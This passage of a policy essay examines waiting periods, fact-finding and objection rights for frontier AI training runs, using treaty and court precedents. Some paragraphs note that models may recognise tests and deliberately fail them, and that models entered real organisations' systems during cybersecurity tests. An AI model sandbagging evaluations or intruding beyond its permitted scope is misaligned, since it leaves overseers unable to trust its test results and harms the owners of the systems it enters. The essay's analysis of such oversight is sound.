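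The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on living modified organisms, goes further. A country that receives a request to import modified seeds for planting can refuse them, and its silence never counts as consent. This works for seeds because the exporter deals with one country and customs officers can stop the shipment. A training run may affect nearly every country. If silence counted as refusal, a single country could block the run by not replying, and the World Bank has found that many states never answer notices about rivers.

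If nobody objects to an AI training run during the waiting period, the developer should be allowed to proceed. The developer would then need a strong reason not to start early, and the EU's system for technical rules shows how a law could provide one. A member state that wants to regulate a product must send the Commission its draft and wait. In 1998 Italy adopted a law on olive oil labels before its waiting period was over. A buyer refused to pay Unilever for oil that lacked the new label, and the EU's highest court held in 2000 that the Italian judge could not apply the law. Nobody had to prove that the labels were harmful. An AI law could similarly bar a developer from selling a model if it began training during the waiting period, which would be a stronger penalty than the declaration Argentina won over the pulp mill.

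### The dispute over 90, 30 and 14 days

In May 2026, the American government debated how long AI releases should wait. The draft of Executive Order 14409 still allowed 90 days of access before release, while some companies wanted 14 days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. President Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but called off the signing that day. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not "want to do anything that's going to get in the way of that". Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they supported voluntary testing.

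The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to the vice-president, called this a "minor win" for the technology industry in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. He thought the rest of the order was much the same as before, and that companies still feared the voluntary system would become mandatory.

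The 30 days are a maximum period of access. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that a company does not have to wait the full month or hold back a model until the evaluators finish. In principle, a developer could give the agencies a model on Monday and release it on Friday. The shutdown of Fable 5 ten days later gave companies a good reason not to do this.

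### How long do reviews really take?

A short formal waiting period can still lead to a long delay. Merger review is fairly predictable, and in a typical year the agencies demand more information about only around 2% of the deals reported to them. However, an in-depth review takes several months, according to Applied Antitrust (2025).

US environmental review is the usual example of how waiting can cause long delays. Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that full environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average, with a median of 3.5 years. Opponents could then sue. The Breakthrough Institute, a think-tank that favours faster permits, found that appeals decided between 2013 and 2022 ended an average of 4.2 years after the review was published.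 The agencies won about 80% of these cases.

Those figures describe the worst cases. Fewer than 1% of federal environmental reviews require a full statement, and most of those never reach an appeal court. Public participation took up little of the time. Under the rules then in force, the public had at least 45 days to comment on a draft, and the agency had to wait 30 days after publishing the final version. Most of the delay came from lawsuits and from writing the studies, which grew longer as agencies tried to protect themselves against being sued.

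A fixed period for objections to a training run would not necessarily cause that kind of delay, but a duty to study every possible effect beforehand could, especially if anyone could then ask a judge to find the study incomplete. In 2023, Congress set a two-year deadline for full environmental impact statements, but many AI models have a useful life shorter than that.

### What would idle chips cost?

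The cluster in the earlier example has 100,000 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, its time costs $4.8 million a day:

cost of waiting = chips × price per hour × 24 × days × (1 − share of value recovered).

If the chips sit idle during the wait, the developer recovers none of the value of the lost chip time. A 30-day wait then costs $144 million, and a six-month wait (182 days) costs about $874 million, which is more than the $694 million of chip time in the 145-day run. A developer facing six months of idle chips would have good reason to move the run abroad or drop it.

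But chips can do other work while a run waits, such as processing customers' queries, running small experiments or training an existing model further.

| Share of the chips' value recovered | Cost of 30 days | Cost of 182 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | $144 million | $874 million |
| Half | $72 million | $437 million |
| 80% | $29 million | $175 million |

It is hard to say which row is most realistic. Final training runs use a small share of leading developers' research computing, so these developers usually have plenty of other work to run during a delay. But a company would already have run its most valuable experiments, so the remaining work would be worth less, and a small developer that rented the cluster for one run might have nothing else to run on it.

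Early notice avoids most of this cost. In the example, the developer sends its notice on 1 May, 123 days before the planned start on 1 September. A 90-day standstill would end on 30 July, while engineers were still preparing the data and testing the code. The developer would lose chip time only if someone extended the standstill past 1 September.

Waiting before release costs more, because the model is ready to earn money. Suppose it would bring in $500 million a month more than the model it replaces. Waiting a month would reduce revenue during that month by $500 million, even if the chips stayed in use. The company would lose that money permanently if the next model arrived on its original date, but would only receive it later if the whole schedule moved back.

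### What can people do with the time?

The best reason to wait is that some steps cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model's parameters or, for now, training on an author's book. Developers can fairly reply that much of training is reversible, because a company can delete a model if nobody else has a copy. So an objection only to how the finished model will be used doesn't have to delay pretraining, as long as the developer has to deal with it before release. Objections to the training data have to be dealt with before training starts.

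Waiting also gives objectors some bargaining power. Meta excluded private posts from its training plan within days of the first complaints, while the plan was still pending. The people of Southaven had much less influence once xAI's turbines were running. Objectors can abuse this power by demanding money for something unrelated to the harm they fear. Extending the wait only for reasons given in the original objection would limit this abuse, though it would not stop private deals.

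The third use of the time is to prepare defences. The best evidence on how that works comes from Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, about two months before the public release of Fable 5.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. These are Anthropic's own figures, but outside firms checked part of its separate scan of open-source software, the freely shared code that much of the internet runs on. Of 1,752 flaws that the model rated as serious and people then assessed, about 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model estimated.

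Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, many of whom are volunteers, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Anthropic expected more fixes, since maintainers customarily get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. But some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

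On average, maintainers took two weeks to fix a serious flaw, so a 14-day wait would leave a hospital no time to install the fix, and a 30-day wait would leave it about two weeks. A 90-day wait would match the custom among security researchers. For models that are very good at hacking, the rejected draft of the executive order was probably closer to what defenders need than the signed order.

Late recipients gained much less. On 2 June, a week before the public release, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. Fable's safeguards gave them some further protection, but most of them could not have fixed much in a week.

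Project Glasswing shows that a company can delay a release for the sake of outsiders and survive commercially, although it was not a notice and objection procedure. Anthropic chose the partners and decided when the head start would end, and nobody had a right to ask for another month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

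### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted time to protect the model's parameters better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January.

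Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when the safety work is good enough. The company had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in a securities filing on 26 October. Tech Trenches accepts that the filing makes the delay more believable, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Under a notice and objection procedure, the developer would have had to announce the planned start date beforehand.

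Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security research may go ahead. Amodei wants a law that would require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

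The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay, so the run can use better methods when it starts.

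The 14-day rule would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept following it as AI took over more of AI research. It would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The rule temporarily keeps each new model from speeding up work on its successor. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the same two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days and that a 60-day wait would postpone it by 126 days. They use the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent support for that model.

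These forecasts are very uncertain, and they don't measure what most objectors want. A standstill of a few weeks before one run will not give humanity much longer to prepare for superintelligence, but it is all an author needs to have her book removed from the data, however fast the rest of the field moves.

### Rivals who do not wait

The most common argument against waiting is that China won't wait. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing AI development, and Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

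Losing ground to rivals is a serious objection to a long standstill. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as considering six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American developers trained a new generation of models every six months and lost 30 days each time, they would lose about 60 days a year. A rival that never waited would then close a gap of 6 to 12 months in roughly three to six years.

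That calculation assumes that each day of waiting delays progress by a full day. The AI Futures Project estimates that waiting 42 days before pretraining delays progress by 2 or 3 days. Anyone who cites that estimate to argue that the wait hardly improves safety should also accept that it hardly helps China. If the wait is instead a large sacrifice in the race, it probably provides more time for safety than the estimate suggests.

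A company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule requiring every American developer to wait would remove much of that disadvantage among them, which helps explain why people inside these companies want governments involved. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of leading American developers signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development.

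Opinions differ on how much delay the American lead over China allows. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, believes the lead is larger than Amodei says and that the United States has other ways of restraining China. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, so the two countries would need an agreement. Neither view counts against a standstill of a month or two that overlaps with planning.

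Waiting makes less sense once a rival has released a model with the same dangerous ability. If anyone can already download a model that breaks into hospital networks, holding back a similar one protects the hospitals very little. The rule could allow early termination, as merger review does, so that a developer could ask to end the pre-release standstill when a comparable model becomes public. The developer would have to prove that the two models were comparable, and it has an obvious interest in exaggerating the similarity.

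### Tactical objections and lost benefits

A competitor could object to a run simply to slow it down, and so could someone who opposes all AI development. The environmental lawsuits lasted for years even though opponents lost about four appeals in five. Some of those opponents surely sued in good faith, but that did not shorten the delay.

The law of shared rivers limits the problem by allowing only a fixed number of pauses for each plan. An AI rule should be stricter, because six months matter much more to a training run than to a dam. Everyone could object during the same period, say 60 days, so that additional objections would not lengthen the wait. Objectors could ask an independent body for a single extension of up to 30 days, which it could grant only if the objection gave evidence of serious harm that the developer could still prevent. If the notice were sent on 1 May, the standstill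 would end by 30 July at the latest.

Waiting also delays any good the model would do. Fist and Khan list new cures for disease among the possible benefits of faster progress. If a model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a month, a 30-day wait before its release could lead to about 1,000 more deaths, though nobody could identify which deaths the wait had caused. A government that counts the possible victims of a release should count these people too.

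But few models would save so many lives in their first month, since hospitals take time to adopt anything new. People can also keep using the previous model while they wait. The developer could give early access for urgent uses that carry little risk, much as Project Glasswing did for software companies. The lost benefits are a good argument against long waits before release, but a weak argument against a standstill that ends before the developer is ready to train.

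### Prior restraint and due process

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits how the government could impose a wait. Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from publishing something until an official approves it.

Whether an AI model counts as speech is unsettled. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. A trial judge held that the First Amendment protected his source code, the version of a program that people write and read. No higher court set a binding precedent in the dispute. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its parameters, which are instructions for a machine and communicate nothing to a human reader.

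Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a requirement to get approval before releasing a model, even if models count as speech, provided the procedure has proper safeguards. They see much more difficulty in classifying AI research as secret, which would require the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A notice that made a developer publish its research methods would raise different problems, but a standstill doesn't require that.

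The Supreme Court set out the safeguards in 1965, in a case about a Maryland law that required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. The Court said the censor must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must prove that the film was unprotected. The court hearing the case must then rule quickly. A standstill that expired after 60 days unless the government sued would fit these requirements fairly well, but one that lasted until an official was satisfied would not. A wait before training should be easier to defend than a wait before release, because the developer has nothing to publish yet.

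Due process separately requires the government, in general, to give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away something to which they have a legal right. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk negligible for a well-designed approval system, but they advise lawmakers to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Their advice looks wise after the shutdown of Fable 5, which was already on the market. Amodei now supports giving the government power to block training and releases, but only under "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", as Lifland quotes him.

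A president probably could not create a binding standstill alone. Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency regulates something of such economic importance. They also warn that the ordinary procedure for writing federal rules may be too slow for AI. Congress could avoid this problem by setting the standstill's length in the law and letting the agency adjust only which models are covered.

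## Who should establish the facts and settle the dispute?

A standstill gives a developer and an objector time to agree, but they may still disagree when it ends. If a hospital group says that a model can break into its network and the developer says it cannot, somebody has to test the model, and somebody has to decide what the developer may do next. An engineer who can do the testing might be a poor judge of the law. India and Pakistan have a treaty that gives the two jobs to different people, but they have argued for ten years over which of those people should hear their case.

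### Three stages on the Indus

The Indus Waters Treaty, which the World Bank brokered in 1960, gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones. India may still build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers before they reach Pakistan, if the designs stay within the treaty's limits.

Objections to a design escalate in stages, according to the law firm Aceris Law. Questions go first to the Permanent Indus Commission, which has one commissioner from each country. If the commissioners can't agree, certain technical differences may go to a neutral expert, an engineer. Other unresolved disputes may go to a court of arbitration.

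This works only if everyone can tell an engineering question from a legal one. For example, an engineer can calculate pondage, the amount of water a plant may store behind its dam, but only after someone has decided how to read the treaty's rules.

Pakistan objected to two Indian plants, the 330-megawatt Kishenganga and the 850-megawatt Ratle, partly because of their pondage. According to ThePrint, Pakistan asked for arbitration in 2016, and India replied that the matter belonged before a neutral expert. The World Bank, which has a role in appointing both arbitrators and neutral experts, put off choosing between the two procedures for years, then let both begin in October 2022. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)* records that the Bank appointed Michel Lino as neutral expert on 13 October.

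India boycotted the court of arbitration, arguing that the treaty did not allow two proceedings on the same issues. The worry was fair because the expert and the arbitrators could contradict each other. The court still held unanimously in July 2023 that it could hear the case, The Wire reports. In January 2025 Lino decided that he could hear it too, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026) confirms. After more than eight years, the two countries had settled only who would hear the case, and India accepted the expert but not the court.

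### What India's suspension did

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance". In June the court ruled that this did not affect its power to decide the case, according to Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India's IWT suspension* (2025).

On 31 August 2026 the court ruled unanimously that the treaty remained fully in force. According to Daily Sabah's *Int'l panel rules India to comply with water-sharing with Pakistan*, the court reasoned that the treaty has no clause that lets one country suspend it, and that India's allegations about terrorism, even if true, would not amount to a material breach of an agreement about water.

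The court also barred India from pouring concrete for Ratle's dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after the neutral expert's final decision. The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules* says that the expert's work had stopped when India suspended the treaty. The court expects his decision in July 2027, according to its statement quoted in *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan* (Latif, 2026). So both the court's and the expert's proceedings formally survived the suspension.

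They have achieved little in practice. India replied that the court's pronouncements would have "no effect" on its projects. A Permanent Court of Arbitration document from the expert's proceedings quotes a complaint about press reports that construction at Ratle had sped up since the suspension. Ranjan notes in *India and Pakistan's water treaty was active for more than six decades* that the court cannot make India comply, but that Pakistan can use the ruling to win diplomatic support, as the Philippines did after its 2016 case against China.

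A boycott would be less effective for an AI developer that wants to sell its model in the country whose regulator it ignores, because that regulator can block sales there. The long argument over who decides could more easily recur. An AI rule could avoid it by sending every dispute to a technical expert first and letting only that expert refer legal questions to a court. Most disputes about a training run depend on facts about the model, so few would go to the expert when they belonged in court.

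### Fukushima: expert findings and a seafood ban

Since the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, its operator, TEPCO, has had to store the water that cools the melted fuel. A treatment system called ALPS removes most of the radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. In April 2021 Japan announced that it would dilute the treated water and release it into the Pacific over several decades, starting about two years later.

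Japan asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to review the plan. Japan and the IAEA signed terms of reference on 8 July 2021, and the agency delivered its report on 4 July 2023, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Publication of the IAEA Comprehensive Report on the Safety Review* (2023). TEPCO's *Safety review by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lists outside experts on the task force from countries including China, South Korea, Russia and the Marshall Islands. According to the IAEA, the review ran alongside the Japanese regulator's own so that the regulator could use what the task force learned. The IAEA review probably delayed the release very little, since TEPCO needed most of that time to build the discharge tunnel and obtain its permit.

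The IAEA concluded that Japan's plan to discharge treated water from Fukushima was consistent with international safety standards and that the radiological effect on people and the environment would be negligible. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement" of Japan's policy, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima ALPS-Treated Water Discharge*. He then travelled to explain the findings in South Korea, New Zealand and the Cook Islands, which chaired the Pacific Islands Forum. The release began on 24 August 2023, about seven weeks after the report.

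China banned all Japanese seafood the same day, although a Chinese expert had sat on the task force. The Chinese government argued that Japan had picked the option cheapest for itself and passed the risk to its neighbours. A panel of scientists appointed by the Pacific Islands Forum thought that TEPCO had sampled too few of its tanks and wanted Japan to study alternatives, such as using the water to make concrete. Some Pacific leaders changed their minds after the IAEA reported. Fiji's prime minister said he was satisfied, but other governments in the region, which has a history of nuclear testing, were not.

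The IAEA could answer the point about tanks but had no mandate to consider alternatives, because Japan requested the review after choosing to release the water. China and the Pacific states did not help write the terms of reference. A fact-finder who starts after the decision and works from one side's question can at best show that the chosen plan is safe.

The objectors did get extensive monitoring. The IAEA reports that TEPCO sends live data from several points of the discharge, and the agency keeps staff at the site. In its first full report after the release began, the IAEA again found the release consistent with safety standards. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA report confirms safety of discharged Fukushima water* describes a similar result in September 2025, with tritium far below the operational limits.

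In September 2024 Japan also accepted wider monitoring, in which Chinese scientists could take their own samples. China resumed some seafood imports in June 2025 but stopped them again that November during a quarrel over Taiwan, so the dispute was evidently never only about radiation. Still, letting China take its own samples moved it further than any IAEA report had. AI developers could similarly let an objector's expert run tests on the model.

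### Who could examine a model?

A fact-finder needs access to the evidence, the skill to understand it and independence from both sides. Each candidate lacks at least one of these.

| Fact-finder | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, such as CAISI or Britain's AI Security Institute | By agreement with the developer | High, with staff who test models full time | From the developer, but not from its own government |
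| EU AI Office | A legal power to demand documents and evaluate models | Can appoint outside experts | From the developer; a foreign government may distrust it |
| Outside evaluator, such as METR | Whatever the developer grants | High, but teams are small | Depends on who pays and who can stop publication |
| Panel named by the two sides | None, unless a law or contract provides it | Depends on whom they can recruit | Balanced, if the chair has no ties to either |

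Access to evidence matters most, because the developer holds almost all of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. In August, while assembling records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and they found a fourth intrusion. Anthropic then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The company seems to have searched in good faith the first time, but an outside request led it to the missing case.

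Skill is scarce partly because the science is new. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to pass. An expert with the logs can therefore establish fairly well what a model did last month, but cannot predict nearly as well what it would do next year with more tools and freedom.

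Evaluators differ in their financial independence from developers. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's first "embedded evaluator", an outsider with roughly an employee's access, is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which other evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They are right, and Anthropic should have recognized this if it wants its critics to believe the results.

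METR has since placed six researchers inside Anthropic as well. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and contrasts them with the resident teams that examine large banks. Six people could still settle one well-defined dispute, which is a far smaller job than auditing a company.

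A panel named by the two sides, as in the river convention, would be the easiest for a foreign government or a hospital to trust. It would also be the slowest to assemble, because many people who understand these models have worked for the companies that build them. An agreed roster of people who had already disclosed their interests and signed confidentiality terms would save weeks.

### What METR could and could not establish

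Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. It bases this on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Numbering the claims helps objectors because they can challenge a single claim instead of the whole document.

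In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

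The reviewers had only the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence as Anthropic presented it, but without the underlying data they could not tell whether that evidence was complete. Anthropic's first search for intrusions, for example, was incomplete but would have looked complete in a written report.

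The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An objector with only the public version could not have found this out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions, but a fact-finder in a dispute should not have to depend on one side's goodwill.

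METR had far more evidence for its next review, which covered the risk that AI will automate AI research. For about eleven weeks it examined internal data and interviewed staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. It also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates, Scripps News reports, and METR's researchers disagreed on some points.

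The terms were better this time. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any removal and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. A fact-finder in an AI dispute needs at least that right, because readers who know that something is missing can give the conclusion less weight.

### Who has to prove what?

The party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In the Pulp Mills case, that party was Argentina, the objector, which could not show that the mill harmed the river. An objector to a training run would have a harder time gathering evidence than Argentina, which could take samples of the water.

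An earlier METR review shows how much the burden of proof can matter. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic relied heavily on a small staff survey, and the company's summary of it counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because its own tests supported the conclusion, as did the absence of any public sign that the model was automating research in a key field.

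Whichever side had to prove its case would have lost, because Anthropic could not have proved its claim with its own report and an objector could not have proved the opposite. Some of the reassuring evidence appeared only after the model's release, so a tribunal sitting before then could not have used it.

Suppose the hospital group objects to a developer's plan to give a finished model access to the live internet. A neutral expert builds a copy of the hospital's network and has the model attack it 20 times, and every attack fails.

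If the hospital has to prove that the model can break in, it loses, since the model never did. Now suppose that the developer has to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one attack in a hundred would succeed. A model that succeeded 14% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing 20 times in a row, because

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The test therefore can't rule out a success rate of nearly 14%, and the developer loses on the same evidence. To win, the developer would need 299 failures in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

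A company that trains models can easily run 299 attacks on a copied network, so it is reasonable to put the burden on the developer here. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model is really trying. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and a model that held back on purpose could fail all 299 times even if it were able to succeed.

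Tests cannot prove that a model will never deceive anyone, so a developer that had to prove this could never train one. Requiring the objector to prove harm would be as bad, because an objector without access to the model can prove almost nothing about it. A workable rule would split the burden of proof. The objector would first present enough evidence to make the harm plausible, such as a similar intrusion by an earlier model. The developer would then have to answer with tests and records that meet a standard fixed in advance. If the developer withheld a record that it could safely have shown to the expert, the expert would assume that the record supported the objector. Under that rule, Meta would have gained little by giving the Cologne court a two-page excerpt.

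### How much evidence justifies a halt?

A decision-maker may have to act before the expert finishes. International courts usually ask whether the objector has a plausible case, whether the harm would be irreparable and whether it could happen before the final ruling. That leaves out what the halt would cost the other side. A rough way to include it is to halt the work if

p × H > C,

where p is the probability that the halt would prevent the harm, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the halt.

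In the earlier example, a 30-day halt would cost the developer $144 million in idle chips. If the halt is meant to prevent an attack that would do $5 billion of damage, it is worthwhile when p is above 2.9%. If the chips can do other work and the halt costs only $29 million, the threshold drops to 0.6%. A halt that stops less work costs less and so needs less evidence to justify it, although nobody can estimate such probabilities to a tenth of a percent.

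The order on the Ratle plant is a good example of a narrow halt. India may keep building most of the plant, but it may not raise the dam wall and the intake past certain heights, because that work would be hard to undo if the expert later rejected the design. The order ends 90 days after the expert's decision, so any delay in the decision prolongs the halt, which gives Pakistan a reason to draw out the argument. An order about a training run should therefore also have a latest end date, which applies even if the expert has not yet decided. It could be just as narrow, and let pretraining continue but keep the model off the live internet, or let the company sell access but require it to keep the parameters private.

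Objectors may be unable to afford a preliminary injunction. American courts normally require anyone who wins one to put up security in case the order turns out to have been wrong, and an author or county hospital could not put up $144 million. Judges have often accepted token sums in environmental cases, and an AI rule should allow the same once a neutral expert has found that the objection is serious.

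### What can the decision-maker order?

Imposing conditions on the training run will be enough to settle most objections. For example, ordering that the model use stored copies of public websites instead of the live sites would make its training somewhat less realistic but would not delay the run.

Monitoring suits a harm that is uncertain but easy to spot early. At Fukushima, outsiders measure the water as it is discharged. For AI agents, an outside body could read a sample of the logs each week and notify the owner of any system an agent had entered. Somebody must also have the power to stop the agents when the logs show a problem, or owners will only learn of intrusions after they happen.

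Compensation works where someone can put a figure on the loss, such as the cost of rebuilding a server or the licence fee for a book. It is inadequate for an epidemic, which could cost far more than any developer owns. A tribunal could require insurance or a deposit before the run starts, but insurers have little experience to help them price such a policy.

Suspension makes sense when the developer can fix the problem and the order specifies what would count as fixed. Anthropic had no such target when the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 without giving specific details of its concern. If the hospital won the dispute over the 20 attacks, the order could suspend internet access until the model had failed 299 attacks in a row or the hospital had repaired the weakness the model was exploiting.

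Refusal should be rare, and it can apply to a single step. Suppose an expert found that a model reliably helped people with little training to make a dangerous virus. A tribunal could permanently forbid the developer to publish the model's parameters but still let it sell access behind filters the expert had tested. Refusing the training run itself would require much stronger evidence, because at that stage the expert would have only a forecast to examine.

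## Who may object when the harm is spread over everyone?

A hospital owns its network, so it can object to a model that might attack that network. Nobody has a comparable connection to a worldwide epidemic or a loss of control over AI. Such harm is diffuse, in that no one person's share of it stands out. There is also no obvious person to notify, and notifying all eight billion people would in practice mean publishing a web page.

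Objectors face a bigger obstacle in court. To sue in a US federal court, a person needs standing, which requires a personal injury, a causal link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a good chance that a court order would help. A slight extra risk to everyone is hard to present as a personal injury, and before the harm happens there is little to trace to a particular developer.

### One in a million, eight billion times

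Suppose that a training run gives each of eight billion people an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying, and that each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. The finished model might occasionally give dangerous medical advice, for example. The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

If a training run gave each of 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, it would almost certainly kill between 7,700 and 8,300 of them. Any court would stop a company that was about to kill 8,000 people whose names it knew. But when the risk is spread over everyone, each person has only a tiny complaint. US agencies typically value avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death at a little over $10 per person. Nobody hires a lawyer over $10, even though the worldwide total would be more than $80 billion.

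Philosophers disagree about whether such weak claims add up. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) starts from a common view that enough lost limbs can outweigh one death but no number of headaches can. It is unclear whether a tiny risk of death should be treated like a death or like a headache. Some philosophers consider only each person's risk beforehand, so they treat it like a headache.

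Francis argues against rules that compare individual risks by describing a choice between two rescues. One would save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die, and the other would save 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker's risk is only one in 10,000, so such a rule favours saving Ted and letting the 800 die. It is hard to justify letting them die on the ground that nobody could identify them in advance. Courts come close to doing this when they decide standing by how much each plaintiff could lose.

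In 2006, a federal appeals court in Washington briefly took a different approach when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule raised each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer by about one in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would get cancer, and they heard the case. By that reasoning, an association would need about a million members to expect one of them to die from the training run above. But in 2009 the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that an association could not rely on statistics like these and had to identify a member who would be harmed, which nobody can do in advance when everyone faces the same risk.

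### When everyone dies or nobody does

Now suppose that the risk is a single event, such as a loss of control, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody.

| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | One in a million | One in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Most likely outcome | About 8,000 deaths | No deaths |
| Worst realistic outcome | A few hundred more | Eight billion deaths |
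| Compensation afterwards | Possible | Impossible |

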